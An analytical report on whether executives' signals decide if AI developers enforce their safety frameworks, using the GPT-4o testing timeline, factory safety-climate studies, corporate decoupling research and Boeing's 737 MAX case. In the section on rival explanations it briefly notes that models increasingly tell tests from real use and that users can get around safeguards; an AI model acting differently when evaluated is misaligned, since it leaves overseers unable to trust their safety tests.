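# Does leadership signaling determine whether AI safety policies are enforced?

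## What would show that leaders' attitudes decide enforcement

An AI safety policy is a developer's written commitment on how it will test its systems for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most are voluntary. The executives who approve these policies also set launch dates, budgets and promotions. Researchers in other industries have argued for decades that staff learn whether they are expected to follow a rule more from those decisions than from the rule itself. It is hard to tell how far this holds for AI companies, partly because people mean different things by the claim and partly because most known cases have more than one possible explanation.

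OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows the difficulty on a small scale. The company had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and it had a new protocol for catching models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the protocol to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week was enough, though "squeezed", and that executives had agreed to launch an earlier version that the team had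 already tested if the results looked alarming.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI ran the tests, and its leaders fixed the date first.

### Terms

A stated policy is a written safety commitment that a company has published or adopted internally. Enforcement means carrying it out when doing so means giving up time, money or a product launch. A company that runs an inexpensive test when it isn't busy is complying with its policy, but this doesn't count as enforcement.

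The most important stated policies at AI companies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the promises in these frameworks are conditional. For example, a developer may promise to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use if a model could meaningfully help novices build biological or chemical weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the elements the frameworks share, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight of how well they carry out the policy.

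A leadership signal is anything executives say, fund, reward, punish or ignore that shows staff how much a policy matters. Setting a launch date can be a signal, as can staying silent after a warning. Nobody can observe an executive's attitude directly, so evidence about attitudes is evidence about signals. Those signals may not match the attitude, since a leader who sincerely supports a policy can still give staff the impression that it doesn't matter.

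Decoupling means adopting a policy on paper without following it in practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to technology companies. Organizations under outside pressure adopt formal structures to look legitimate, while daily work continues out of managers' sight. A school principal, for example, can announce a reform without seeing whether teachers follow it in the classroom. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, adds a gap between means and ends, in which people follow a rule that has little to do with the intended result. An AI company could run every test in its framework and still learn little about whether its model is dangerous, and more committed leaders would not necessarily fix that.

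Safety climate, finally, is employees' shared view of how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. Researchers measure it by survey.

### From signal to practice

Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizational culture, described how leaders embed their priorities in a company. *Embedding Mechanisms* summarizes his work in six items: what leaders measure and attend to, how they react to crises, where they put resources, what they model and teach, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote and push out. When a safety policy stands in the way of a launch, leaders' signals affect practice through a few of these.

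The first thing to establish is who can delay a launch. Ali and colleagues held 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products at technology companies. These workers could give advice but generally could not stop a release. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch. Other staff tend to assume that product managers, who run day-to-day development, can delay a launch. But when Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, they found that product managers regard themselves as upholding standards that their superiors set. If no one below the executive level believes they have the authority to order a delay, staff will infer that the launch date is fixed and that testing has to fit the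 schedule.

Spending is more ambiguous evidence of leaders' attitudes. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described having to ask product teams to pay for new data or a fairness evaluation out of project budgets, which suggests to everyone involved that the work is optional. At OpenAI, the preparedness team's representative said that arranging human evaluators for GPT-4o cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its leaders spent generously on this work but, according to critics, allowed too little time for it.

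The evidence on promotions is less mixed. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so holding back a product hurt a person's career. An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study recalled early advice that if the chief executive ever made ethics one of the company's headline metrics, it "would have just changed everything".

Another sign is how leaders respond to warnings. One worker in the same study called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another left a company because he expected to be the one who found a problem close to launch, with no protection if he reported it. Staff who see a colleague punished for raising a warning have reason to expect the same if they raise one. By contrast, a manager in Smith and colleagues' interviews said that when leaders set a careful tone, others feel free to voice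 their concerns.

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that a single procedure cannot reveal a company's priorities, so workers look for a pattern in what they observe. If managers repeatedly ignore safety, or let it depend on how production is going, workers conclude that they will be rewarded more for speed than for care. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, add that employees attend mostly to situations in which safety and productivity conflict. Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so employees learn little from the statement.

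Supervisors can change how leaders' attitudes affect enforcement. Zohar and Luria found that the climate of the whole organization affected safety behavior entirely through the climate of the work group, and that groups in the same company differed because supervisors applied the same procedures differently. Employees hear a supervisor's praise or criticism daily, while a pay review is months away. A quotation from a chief executive is therefore weak evidence by itself. There should also be evidence that it affected decisions lower in the organization, such as a team lead cutting a test short because of it.

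### Three readings of "determine"

The claim that leadership determines enforcement could mean that leaders' backing is necessary, so that a company enforces a policy only if its leaders back it. It could also mean that their backing is sufficient, so that a company enforces every policy its leaders back. A weaker reading is that leaders' backing is one cause among several, and makes enforcement more likely when everything else is held fixed.

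One clear case of a company that enforced its safety policy even though its leaders did not care, perhaps because a regulator was watching, would show that leaders' concern is not necessary for enforcement. A case in which leaders did care and the policy lapsed anyway would show that their concern is not sufficient. The cases that attract the most attention, in which leaders push for speed and the safety process gives way, fit all three readings, so they don't help distinguish between them.

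Some people hold that leaders' attitudes are enough to ensure enforcement. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health, states that leadership "clearly determines whether or not safety will be achieved in the organization". One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees thought that once leaders tell employees they value responsible AI, "the rest will fall into place". Their survey gives this view less support. About 77% of respondents named unclear standards of responsibility as a challenge, and testers with an enthusiastic executive may still not know what to test. It also seems doubtful that leaders' support is necessary, since Smith and colleagues note from earlier research that either outside pressure or commitment from senior management usually brings practice back into line with policy.

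There is survey evidence for the weaker claim. Respondents who reported leadership commitment had between 1.94 and 4.42 times the odds of adopting each of eight responsible-AI practices, after controls for firm size and industry. The difference in probability is smaller than these figures may suggest, since quadrupling the odds raises a 10% chance to about 31%. The paper's headline figure of "up to fourteen times" refers to written policies on generative AI, which were associated with 14.44 times the odds of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). This is some evidence against the view that written rules count for nothing. But the same people reported both the conditions and the practices at a single point in time, and people who already do careful work may be quicker to notice committed leaders. Respondents also worked in fields from retail to manufacturing, so the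 survey supports an association in ordinary companies but doesn't establish cause and effect at frontier developers.

### Rival explanations

Competition is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from leadership. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. But competition reaches staff through executives, who respond to it by setting a release date. If some chief executives would have waited longer under the same pressure, the executive's attitude mattered. If every chief executive would have chosen the same date, the executive only passed the pressure on, and replacing that person would change little.

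Some policies lapse because nobody knows how to carry them out. For example, a leader can insist on a safety threshold that the company's testers cannot measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, that good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behavior after release, and that users can still get around the best safeguards.

When rules are vague, staff can disagree in good faith about whether anyone broke them. Frontier safety frameworks define their thresholds in different ways and typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. But vagueness can also be deliberate, because executives approve the wording and those who want more discretion may prefer a loose threshold.

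The remaining rival explanation is that outside penalties are weak. Bengio and colleagues describe most AI risk management as voluntary and liability for AI harms as uncertain. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, found that this work narrows to topics covered by existing or likely regulation, problems affecting many users, and crises. It also found that policies were easier to enforce when a company's lawyers had already settled them. If penalties explain most of the variation in enforcement, enforcement should improve when a law takes effect, even where the leaders stay the same. California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026, offers a chance to test this.

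### Four tests for a case

Four questions help to sort a case in which leadership might have decided the outcome from one in which it merely looked bad.

1. Did the signal come before the lapse?
2. Was compliance costly?
3. Did practice differ under different leaders with similar rules?
4. Can a rival explanation account for the result?

The order of events matters because a lapse can change how people describe the climate that preceded it. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010), a study of plants that handle hazardous chemicals, treats safety climate as a leading indicator when researchers link it to later outcomes. For a single company, the equivalent is a dated document such as a memo, schedule, or budget. The GPT-4o case meets this standard because the launch date was set and the party invitation sent before the evaluations.

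Compliance that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of priorities. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents considered and protected data privacy, which an individual can do without delaying anything, while 25% audited their AI tools and 14% did adversarial testing. Clear incentives from the employer were significantly associated with audits but not with the privacy work. At OpenAI, giving the testers more time could have meant moving the launch, which would have been a real sacrifice. But employees expected the model to pass, and the fallback plan meant that a bad result need not have cancelled the event. The case therefore doesn't show whether the company would have given up a launch altogether.

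For AI companies, comparative evidence is the scarcest kind. Zohar and Polachek made a strong comparison by randomly assigning supervisors in one company to receive feedback, or none, on how they talked to workers about safety and productivity. They surveyed the workers before and after. Both groups had the same rules, employer and market, so none of those could easily explain a difference between them. Researchers can't assign chief executives at random, so they have to compare a company before and after a change of leader or tone, or compare companies with similar frameworks. Rival companies, however, differ in much besides their leaders.

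The GPT-4o case is decent evidence that a decision by executives shaped how long the tests took. But competition could explain the launch date, so the case is poor evidence that other executives in the same market would have allowed more time for testing.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once one knows it happened. Planning a party before the tests looks reckless if the model later causes harm, but like ordinary event planning if it does not. The risk of this bias is greatest when readers of an internal exchange over deadlines already know that a cyberattack followed, as at OpenAI in July 2026. Relying on what people wrote at the time helps, as does checking how often the same company sent the same signals before launches that went well.

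The second bias is that we mainly see cases that leaked or reached a court. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting a similar problem in workplace safety, where employees leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. Technology workers have similar reasons to stay silent. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

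Evidence from leaks can be badly misleading. Suppose, as a made-up example, that executives press hard for speed in 50 of 100 launches, and that safety policies lapse in 10 launches from each half. Pressure then makes no difference to how often policies lapse. But if resentful staff leak eight of the ten lapses that happened under pressure and only two of the others, the public knows of ten lapses, eight of them under pressure, and leadership looks like the main cause.

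The bias can also run the other way. A company that frightens its staff may have fewer leaks and so look better than one where people talk freely, and a two-week launch delay caused by a bad test result may never make the news. To correct for this, someone would have to examine uneventful launches as well as notorious ones. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, with little public information and no standard external audit.

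## Studies of leadership and rule-following in other industries

Research on factories and large listed companies offers data on many organizations with comparable rules, counts of how often people followed those rules, and a few experiments. AI companies cannot yet supply this kind of evidence. Most of the research concerns workplace safety rules, such as wearing earplugs or keeping to a marked path, that slow workers down when they obey them. Fewer studies cover corporate ethics programs and plans that boards announced to shareholders.

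### Safety climate in the factory

The psychologist Dov Zohar began this line of research in 1980 by surveying workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies with a 40-item questionnaire on how much safe conduct counted at work. Workers in the same company largely agreed with each other, and inspectors judged safety programs more effective at companies with a better safety climate. The two topics that did most to determine a company's score were workers' perceptions of management's attitude to safety and of whether safety played a part in ordinary production.

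Inspectors judged the programs, so Zohar did not have to rely on workers to describe both their managers and the results. But a single survey of 20 companies can't show whether the managers' attitudes or the results came first, and an inspector who meets an enthusiastic manager may rate the program generously.

*A group-level model of safety climate* (Zohar, 2000) compared 53 work groups in one manufacturing company. The groups had the same formal policies and top managers but differed in how much they thought their supervisors cared about safety. Those differences, measured beforehand, predicted minor injuries over the following five months. Supervisors are the most likely source of the differences. The study can't show the effect of top managers because all the groups had the same ones.

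### Experiments with supervisors

In five companies, Zohar and his colleagues tried changing what supervisors talked about to see whether workers would behave differently.

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an intervention in 18 work groups at a metal-processing plant, with another 18 groups as controls. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest exchange with their supervisor, and supervisors received weekly feedback on how many of these exchanges dealt with safety. Section managers, one level up, saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety had priority.

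Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, repeated the exercise in an oil refinery, a plant making pasta and baked goods, and a dairy plant. This time observers recorded workers' behavior directly, and senior managers received regular summaries, including figures meant to reassure them that output had not fallen. The researchers describe no control group in any of the three companies. Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly divided 26 supervisors at a maker of large metal structures into two groups of 13.

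| Study | Control group | Supervisors' talk | Workers' behavior | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar, 2002 | 18 work groups | Safety came up in 9% of exchanges, then 58% | More use of earplugs | Minor injuries fell; no change in controls |
| Zohar and Luria, refinery section | None | 35%, then 70% | Unsafe acts fell from about 20% to near zero | Not reported |
| Same, baked goods | None | 54%, then 68% | Unsafe acts fell from 16% to near zero | Not reported |
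| Same, dairy | None | 15%, then nearly 50% | Unsafe acts fell to about 30% | Not reported |
| Zohar and Polachek, 2014 | 13 teams, assigned at random | Importance of safety rose from 1.8 to 2.8 out of 3; controls from 1.7 to 1.9 | Audit score rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10; controls went from 6.2 to 6.1 | Not measured |

The 2014 study is the most convincing of these. Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams had received feedback, scored how well each team protected itself against hazards such as fire, electricity and dangerous materials. Workers also rated their own safety behavior, and those ratings rose in both groups, but more in the teams that received feedback. Taking part may have made all the workers slightly more careful, or slightly more likely to describe themselves that way. Nobody counted injuries, and a follow-up planned for a year later was canceled when the company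 changed owners.

The project opened with a meeting that the head of manufacturing called for all the supervisors. They heard that management supported the project and that it aimed to narrow the gap between the company's safety policy and practice on the shop floor. The supervisors in the control group heard this too, but their teams' audit scores did not improve. One meeting is a weak signal, but this announcement of support had no visible effect on hazards without the feedback that followed.

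Managers at all five companies supported the work, however, so nobody knows whether feedback would have worked against their wishes. The auditors in the 2014 study also left out hazards that depended on action by senior management.

The three companies without controls provide weaker evidence about cause. Observers visited twice a week, and people may have behaved better because they were being watched. That is less likely because the observers had also visited for two months beforehand, but anything else that changed during the study could have contributed to the results.

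Workers at the dairy plant were supposed to keep doors shut, a tiresome rule for forklift drivers, who had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it many times a day. Of the three behaviors that observers tracked, this one improved least, and workers were still jamming doors open about 40% of the time at the end. Supervisors' attention had more effect on rules that were easy to follow, which matters here because enforcement, as defined earlier, concerns the burdensome ones.

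### What a correlation of .24 means

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what predicts safe behavior and accidents. It reports each relationship as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means two things do not rise and fall together. The figures here include its correction for imprecise questionnaires.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with following safety rules | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
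|---|---|---|
| Quality of leadership in general | .24 (3 studies) | −.16 (7 studies) |
| Management's commitment to safety, as individuals saw it | .41 (6 studies) | −.21 (7 studies) |
| Management's commitment to safety, as groups saw it | .52 (4 studies) | −.36 (3 studies) |
| Safety climate, as individuals saw it | .48 (18 studies) | −.14 (27 studies) |
| Safety climate, as groups saw it | .40 (4 studies) | −.39 (13 studies) |

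The first row covers whether managers inspire people and get on well with them, without reference to safety. Perceived commitment to safety is much closer to what this report calls a leadership signal, and its correlation with rule-following is roughly twice as large. Knowing how to work safely correlates even more strongly with rule-following, at .60, which counts against the idea that leaders' backing is enough.

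The correlation between leadership and rule-following is .24. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so about 6% of the variation among workers in how well they follow safety rules goes along with variation in the quality of their leaders. Without the correction for imprecise questionnaires, the correlation is .19 and the share is under 4%.

The 6% is a share of the variation in violations, not the share of violations that leaders cause, and it depends on how much the leaders in the sample differ. If every supervisor in a study were equally strict, strictness would explain none of the variation, even if it were the only reason anyone followed the rules. A comparison of AI companies whose executives were all in an equal hurry would have the same problem.

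A correlation that explains a small share of the variance can still reflect a large practical difference. Suppose that half of a workforce has good leaders and half has poor ones, and that half of all workers follow the rules. With a correlation of .24 between leadership and rule-following, 62% of workers with good leaders would follow the rules, compared with 38% of those with poor leaders.

Later meta-analyses examined which styles of leadership help. *Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2012) compared transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision, with transactional ones, who monitor work, correct mistakes and reward results. Both styles were associated with safer behavior, but active monitoring was the one associated with following rules, while inspiration was mainly associated with volunteering for safety work. Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues (2022) compared five styles, two of them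 harmful, in *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety*. Their university's business school suggested in an account of the work (Haskayne School of Business, 2022) that leaders who emphasize change may leave employees unsure what to do, and that other styles often work better for safety. An executive who is an excellent leader by most standards can therefore still do little to improve compliance.

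He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, reversed the usual question by pooling 136 studies of what produces a safety climate, with leadership among the possible causes. This adds evidence on the link between managers and climate, but pooling surveys cannot remove weaknesses that the surveys share.

### Who reported the data, and which came first

In many of these studies, workers rate both their boss and their own behavior in one questionnaire. A worker in a good mood may rate both highly. Among the studies of individuals' safety climate that Christian and colleagues examined, 92% of the measures of behavior and accidents came from the workers themselves.

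If workers' mood affected their reports of both climate and injuries, the correlation between the two should be stronger in studies that rely on those reports. In comparisons between groups, it was weaker. The correlation was −.42 in 11 studies that used medical or government records and −.21 in the two that relied on workers' own reports. This is only a partial check, because it includes just two self-report studies and concerns climate rather than leadership, but it makes it hard to dismiss the whole literature as a product of questionnaires.

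Beus and colleagues found a related fault in the questionnaires. Some include questions about matters that overlap with the accidents they are supposed to predict, which inflates the correlation. When they sorted studies by which measurement came first, they found that injuries predicted a company's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Workers who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that management doesn't care. Even so, perceived management commitment predicted injuries more reliably than the other parts of safety climate they compared.

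The experiments avoid most of this problem because the researchers decided when the supervisors' behavior would change. But there are few such experiments, and they come from one small circle of researchers.

### Ethics programs

Research on corporate misconduct supports the same conclusion, with similar weaknesses. In *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies about their company's ethics program, its leaders, and unethical or illegal behavior at work. The formal features of a program mattered less than whether employees thought the company acted on its policies. Employees reported less misconduct where they believed that leaders took ethics seriously, treated staff fairly and allowed open discussion of ethical questions. Results were worst where the company expected unquestioning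 obedience, or where employees thought the program existed only to protect top management from blame.

Again, the same people described both the leaders and the misconduct, so seeing misconduct may have lowered their opinion of their leaders. Six companies are also too few to compare chief executives. The survey does establish that two companies can have much the same written program while their employees have very different ideas of its purpose.

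In a separate 1999 study of ethics programs at large American firms, Weaver, Treviño and Philip Cochran found that outside pressure was associated with practices that a company can easily keep apart from daily work. Top managers' commitment was associated with both those practices and ones built into the work itself. Outside pressure may therefore produce a policy document more readily than compliance.

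### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not complete

Unlike the studies above, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines a promise that executives made in public and could quietly drop. The promise was a stock repurchase plan, in which a company's board approves buying back a certain number of the company's own shares. Investors tend to welcome the announcement, partly because it suggests that managers will return spare cash instead of spending it on acquisitions or perks. But a plan has no set schedule for purchases, so the company can buy a few shares or none. Like a frontier safety framework, a repurchase plan is a voluntary written commitment that pleases outsiders and reduces executives' discretion if they carry it out.

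The study covered 412 large and medium-sized US firms from 1985 to 1991. These firms adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac found that, on average, a firm bought about 9% of the shares still available under its plan each year. Under earlier plans, firms had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

They then built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four facts:

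- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

Firms with more powerful chief executives completed slightly less of their plans. After controls for cash flow, debt, firm size and other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power was associated with buying about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares in the following year, or roughly one twentieth of the 9% average. Firms also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfinished, or if the firms had earlier adopted executive incentive plans without using them. Both patterns were stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Firms may have learned that nobody would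 object, and powerful chief executives may have been free to act on that.

These data come from financial records, so the same-source problem does not arise, and power was measured a year before the purchases. However, the index measures power, not attitude. Westphal and Zajac assume that chief executives prefer to keep the cash, and they show that firms depart more from their buyback policies when the board is less able to insist on them. A chief executive who wanted the buyback could presumably use the same power to complete it. For safety policies, this suggests asking both what a leader's priorities are and whether anyone can overrule that leader.

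*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) gives a second example, from plans meant to tie executives' pay to long-term performance. In about 54% of cases, the company granted no shares under the plan. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the firm had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely than later ones to intend to use the plans rather than to be seeking legitimacy. If AI companies behave similarly, a framework published after investors and governments have come to expect one deserves more suspicion than an earlier one.

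In *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a University of Illinois report on a later study, the finance professor David Ikenberry said that phantom programs, which managers never intended to pursue, are rare and that most buyback plans have sound economic motives. This is compatible with Westphal and Zajac's finding, because they measured how much companies bought rather than what managers intended. A company may announce a plan in good faith and then stop buying because its shares have become expensive or an opportunity has come up. An AI company that drops part of a safety policy may likewise have a reason that its executives would defend in public.

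### From supervisors to chief executives

Most of the safety evidence is about supervisors. Zohar and Polachek expected changes in how senior managers talk to filter down through the company, but did not test this. Earlier evidence that company climate works through the work group fits their expectation. The baked-goods plant that Zohar and Luria studied offers tentative support too. A multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently become the plant's majority shareholder. Before the intervention began, safety already came up in 54% of supervisors' exchanges there, compared with 15% at the dairy and 25% to 35% at the refinery. The new owner may have caused the difference, but the three plants also differed in their products, hazards and workforces.

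Research on senior managers is harder to interpret. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviews work published between 2015 and 2025 on how senior managers affect safety. One of its five research questions was how the literature defines senior management, so a finding about "leaders" may concern a plant manager in one study and a board in another.

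Distance from the top matters less for some decisions at AI companies. A factory's chief executive can influence whether a particular worker wears gloves only through layers of managers, who may not pass the message on. At an AI developer, executives may set the launch date themselves, and the testers know this. For those decisions, the buyback study is a better guide than the factory studies because the people at the top could also decide directly whether to carry out the policy.

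### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Minor injuries happen often enough for researchers to compare one set of 18 work groups with another, but disasters do not. If a hypothetical kind of plant suffered a catastrophe once in 1,000 years on average, researchers who watched 36 such plants for a year would expect 0.036 catastrophes. Even if careless leadership at every plant made the risk ten times higher, they would most likely still see none. Watching for longer creates another problem, because Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods.

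Success in reducing minor injuries can even mislead a company about its risk of a major accident. In March 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled, leading to an explosion that killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refining processes were safe. Precautions that reduce personal injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding the handrail, do not prevent a tower from overfilling.

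Leadership may also matter more when harm is rare. Zohar and Luria point out that working safely takes immediate time and effort, while its reward is that nothing happens. People give too much weight to the immediate effort and assume that the accident will happen to someone else. Supervisors can counter this because their approval is also immediate. If no one at the company has ever seen a disaster, staff can't learn the value of the rule from experience and have little to go on except how their superiors react. This argument is plausible, but the experiments tested it only on everyday hazards.

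Because disasters are rare, researchers could count compliance instead, as the observers in the dairy did with open doors. At an AI company, they could count whether each test the policy requires ran in full before each launch, since launches happen often enough to provide data.

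## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. The inquiries that followed produced a signed admission by the company, more than 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and its regulator, and several court rulings. Outsiders can therefore compare Boeing's policies with what its staff did in more detail than they can for any AI company. The gap between policy and practice lasted for years even though Boeing's regulator had the power to ground its aircraft.

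### The directive to "not create any differences"

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient airplane. Larger engines changed how the MAX handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that MCAS at first worked only in a rare high-speed maneuver. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole range of flight speeds, including those around takeoff and landing.

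A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly the MAX. A computer course took a few hours, while simulator training cost airlines far more. One of Boeing's stated objectives for the MAX was to have the FAA require no more than the computer course. In 2014 a Boeing technical pilot wrote in an email that if the FAA required more, colleagues would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

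In November 2016 the same pilot, by then in charge of the MAX technical team, discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds. He and a colleague kept this from the FAA's training group, and he twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report. Days before the discovery, he had written about another possible change to the flight controls. He said that one of the program's directives was "to not create any differences", and that telling the FAA about one would threaten the agency's decision on training.

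The FAA group required only the computer course, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

The directive is good evidence of a leadership signal because it came before the deception and disobeying it would have been expensive. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million. But the instruction was to avoid differences, not hide them, and the admitted facts include no order from an executive to deceive anyone. In 2021, the Department of Justice attributed the misconduct to two pilots and concluded that senior management had not facilitated it.

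A jury later acquitted a technical pilot whose main defense was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's culture. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, who handled the case against the company, wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the government's charge and the facts Boeing admitted also pointed to corporate culture, but no trial tested that view. The emails do show that the pilots knew which answer the program wanted, even if nobody told them how to get it.

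### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and more than 1,000 of its employees do this work. The law treats them as separate from Boeing while they do it and requires them to act independently, but their Boeing supervisors still influence their pay and careers.

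In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of whether this arrangement, and Boeing's safety management more broadly, supported a good safety culture. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, lists many changes Boeing had made before the panel first met in March 2023. In 2019 the board set up a permanent safety committee and moved all engineers under the chief engineer, and the company opened Speak Up, a portal for confidential reports. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did. Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021 and an ombudsperson for the delegated staff in 2022.

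In 2020, the FAA also accepted Boeing's safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Acceptance meant that the system met the intent of FAA rules and international standards.

### What the expert panel found

The panel had 24 members, drawn from NASA, the FAA, airlines, other manufacturers, unions, universities and a law firm. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with people ranging from line workers to a member of Boeing's board.

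The panel published its report on February 26, 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing publicly reported daily progress on a "safety journey", but many employees knew little about the safety-culture program or its purpose, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that the new safety system would last. The panel asked Boeing for evidence that it put safety above all other priorities, but the evidence it received did not match the company's descriptions of its commitment.

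Boeing's handling of reports gave employees reason to fear retaliation. The manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate that employee's complaint. Many staff did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved these reports. Boeing's reorganization had given the delegated staff better protection, though managers could still punish them through salary decisions and the ranking used for furloughs. Some said that after they raised concerns, their superiors treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

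Boeing's written procedures closely followed international and FAA standards, and the panel thought the company had written them mainly to show compliance. Most employees could not tell from them what they were supposed to do, and the documents changed constantly. When Boeing revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023, the only explanation it gave for the changes was "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

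The reorganization itself was the clearest case of decoupling. Some delegated engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the procedures the panel read still described the old structure.

Executive pay was another indication of Boeing's priorities. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, though the panel noted that the formula may have changed the following year.

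These findings have limits. The panel relied mostly on qualitative methods and usually wrote "many" or "some" employees, so readers can't tell how common each problem was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's internal documents out of the report. The panel did not investigate accidents, so it has no direct evidence that poor safety culture caused any particular defect.

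Boeing did not dispute the findings in its public reply. In a statement quoted in Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*, the company said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, "but there is more work to do". The FAA said in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one.

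### From deferred prosecution to dismissal

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug filling an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. This happened two days before the end of the three-year term in Boeing's agreement with prosecutors.

Under that agreement, the Department of Justice would not pursue its charge that Boeing had conspired to defraud the United States if the company met certain conditions. One required directors and senior managers to give "strong, explicit, and visible support" to the company's policy against fraud. On May 14, 2024, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an effective program against fraud. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the notice cited the paragraph on senior managers' support, among others. That paragraph also covers middle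 managers and company culture, so the citation alone is not a finding against executives.

The government's detailed reasons are more informative about leadership. According to Troutman (2025), a law firm's account of the case, prosecutors faulted Boeing for not extending its anti-fraud program far enough into quality control and manufacturing. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes "out-of-sequence" work, in which workers finish or correct a job later than planned. Such work is harder and makes defects more likely. Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 identified it as a risk that could lead the company to deliver unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives nevertheless prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work.

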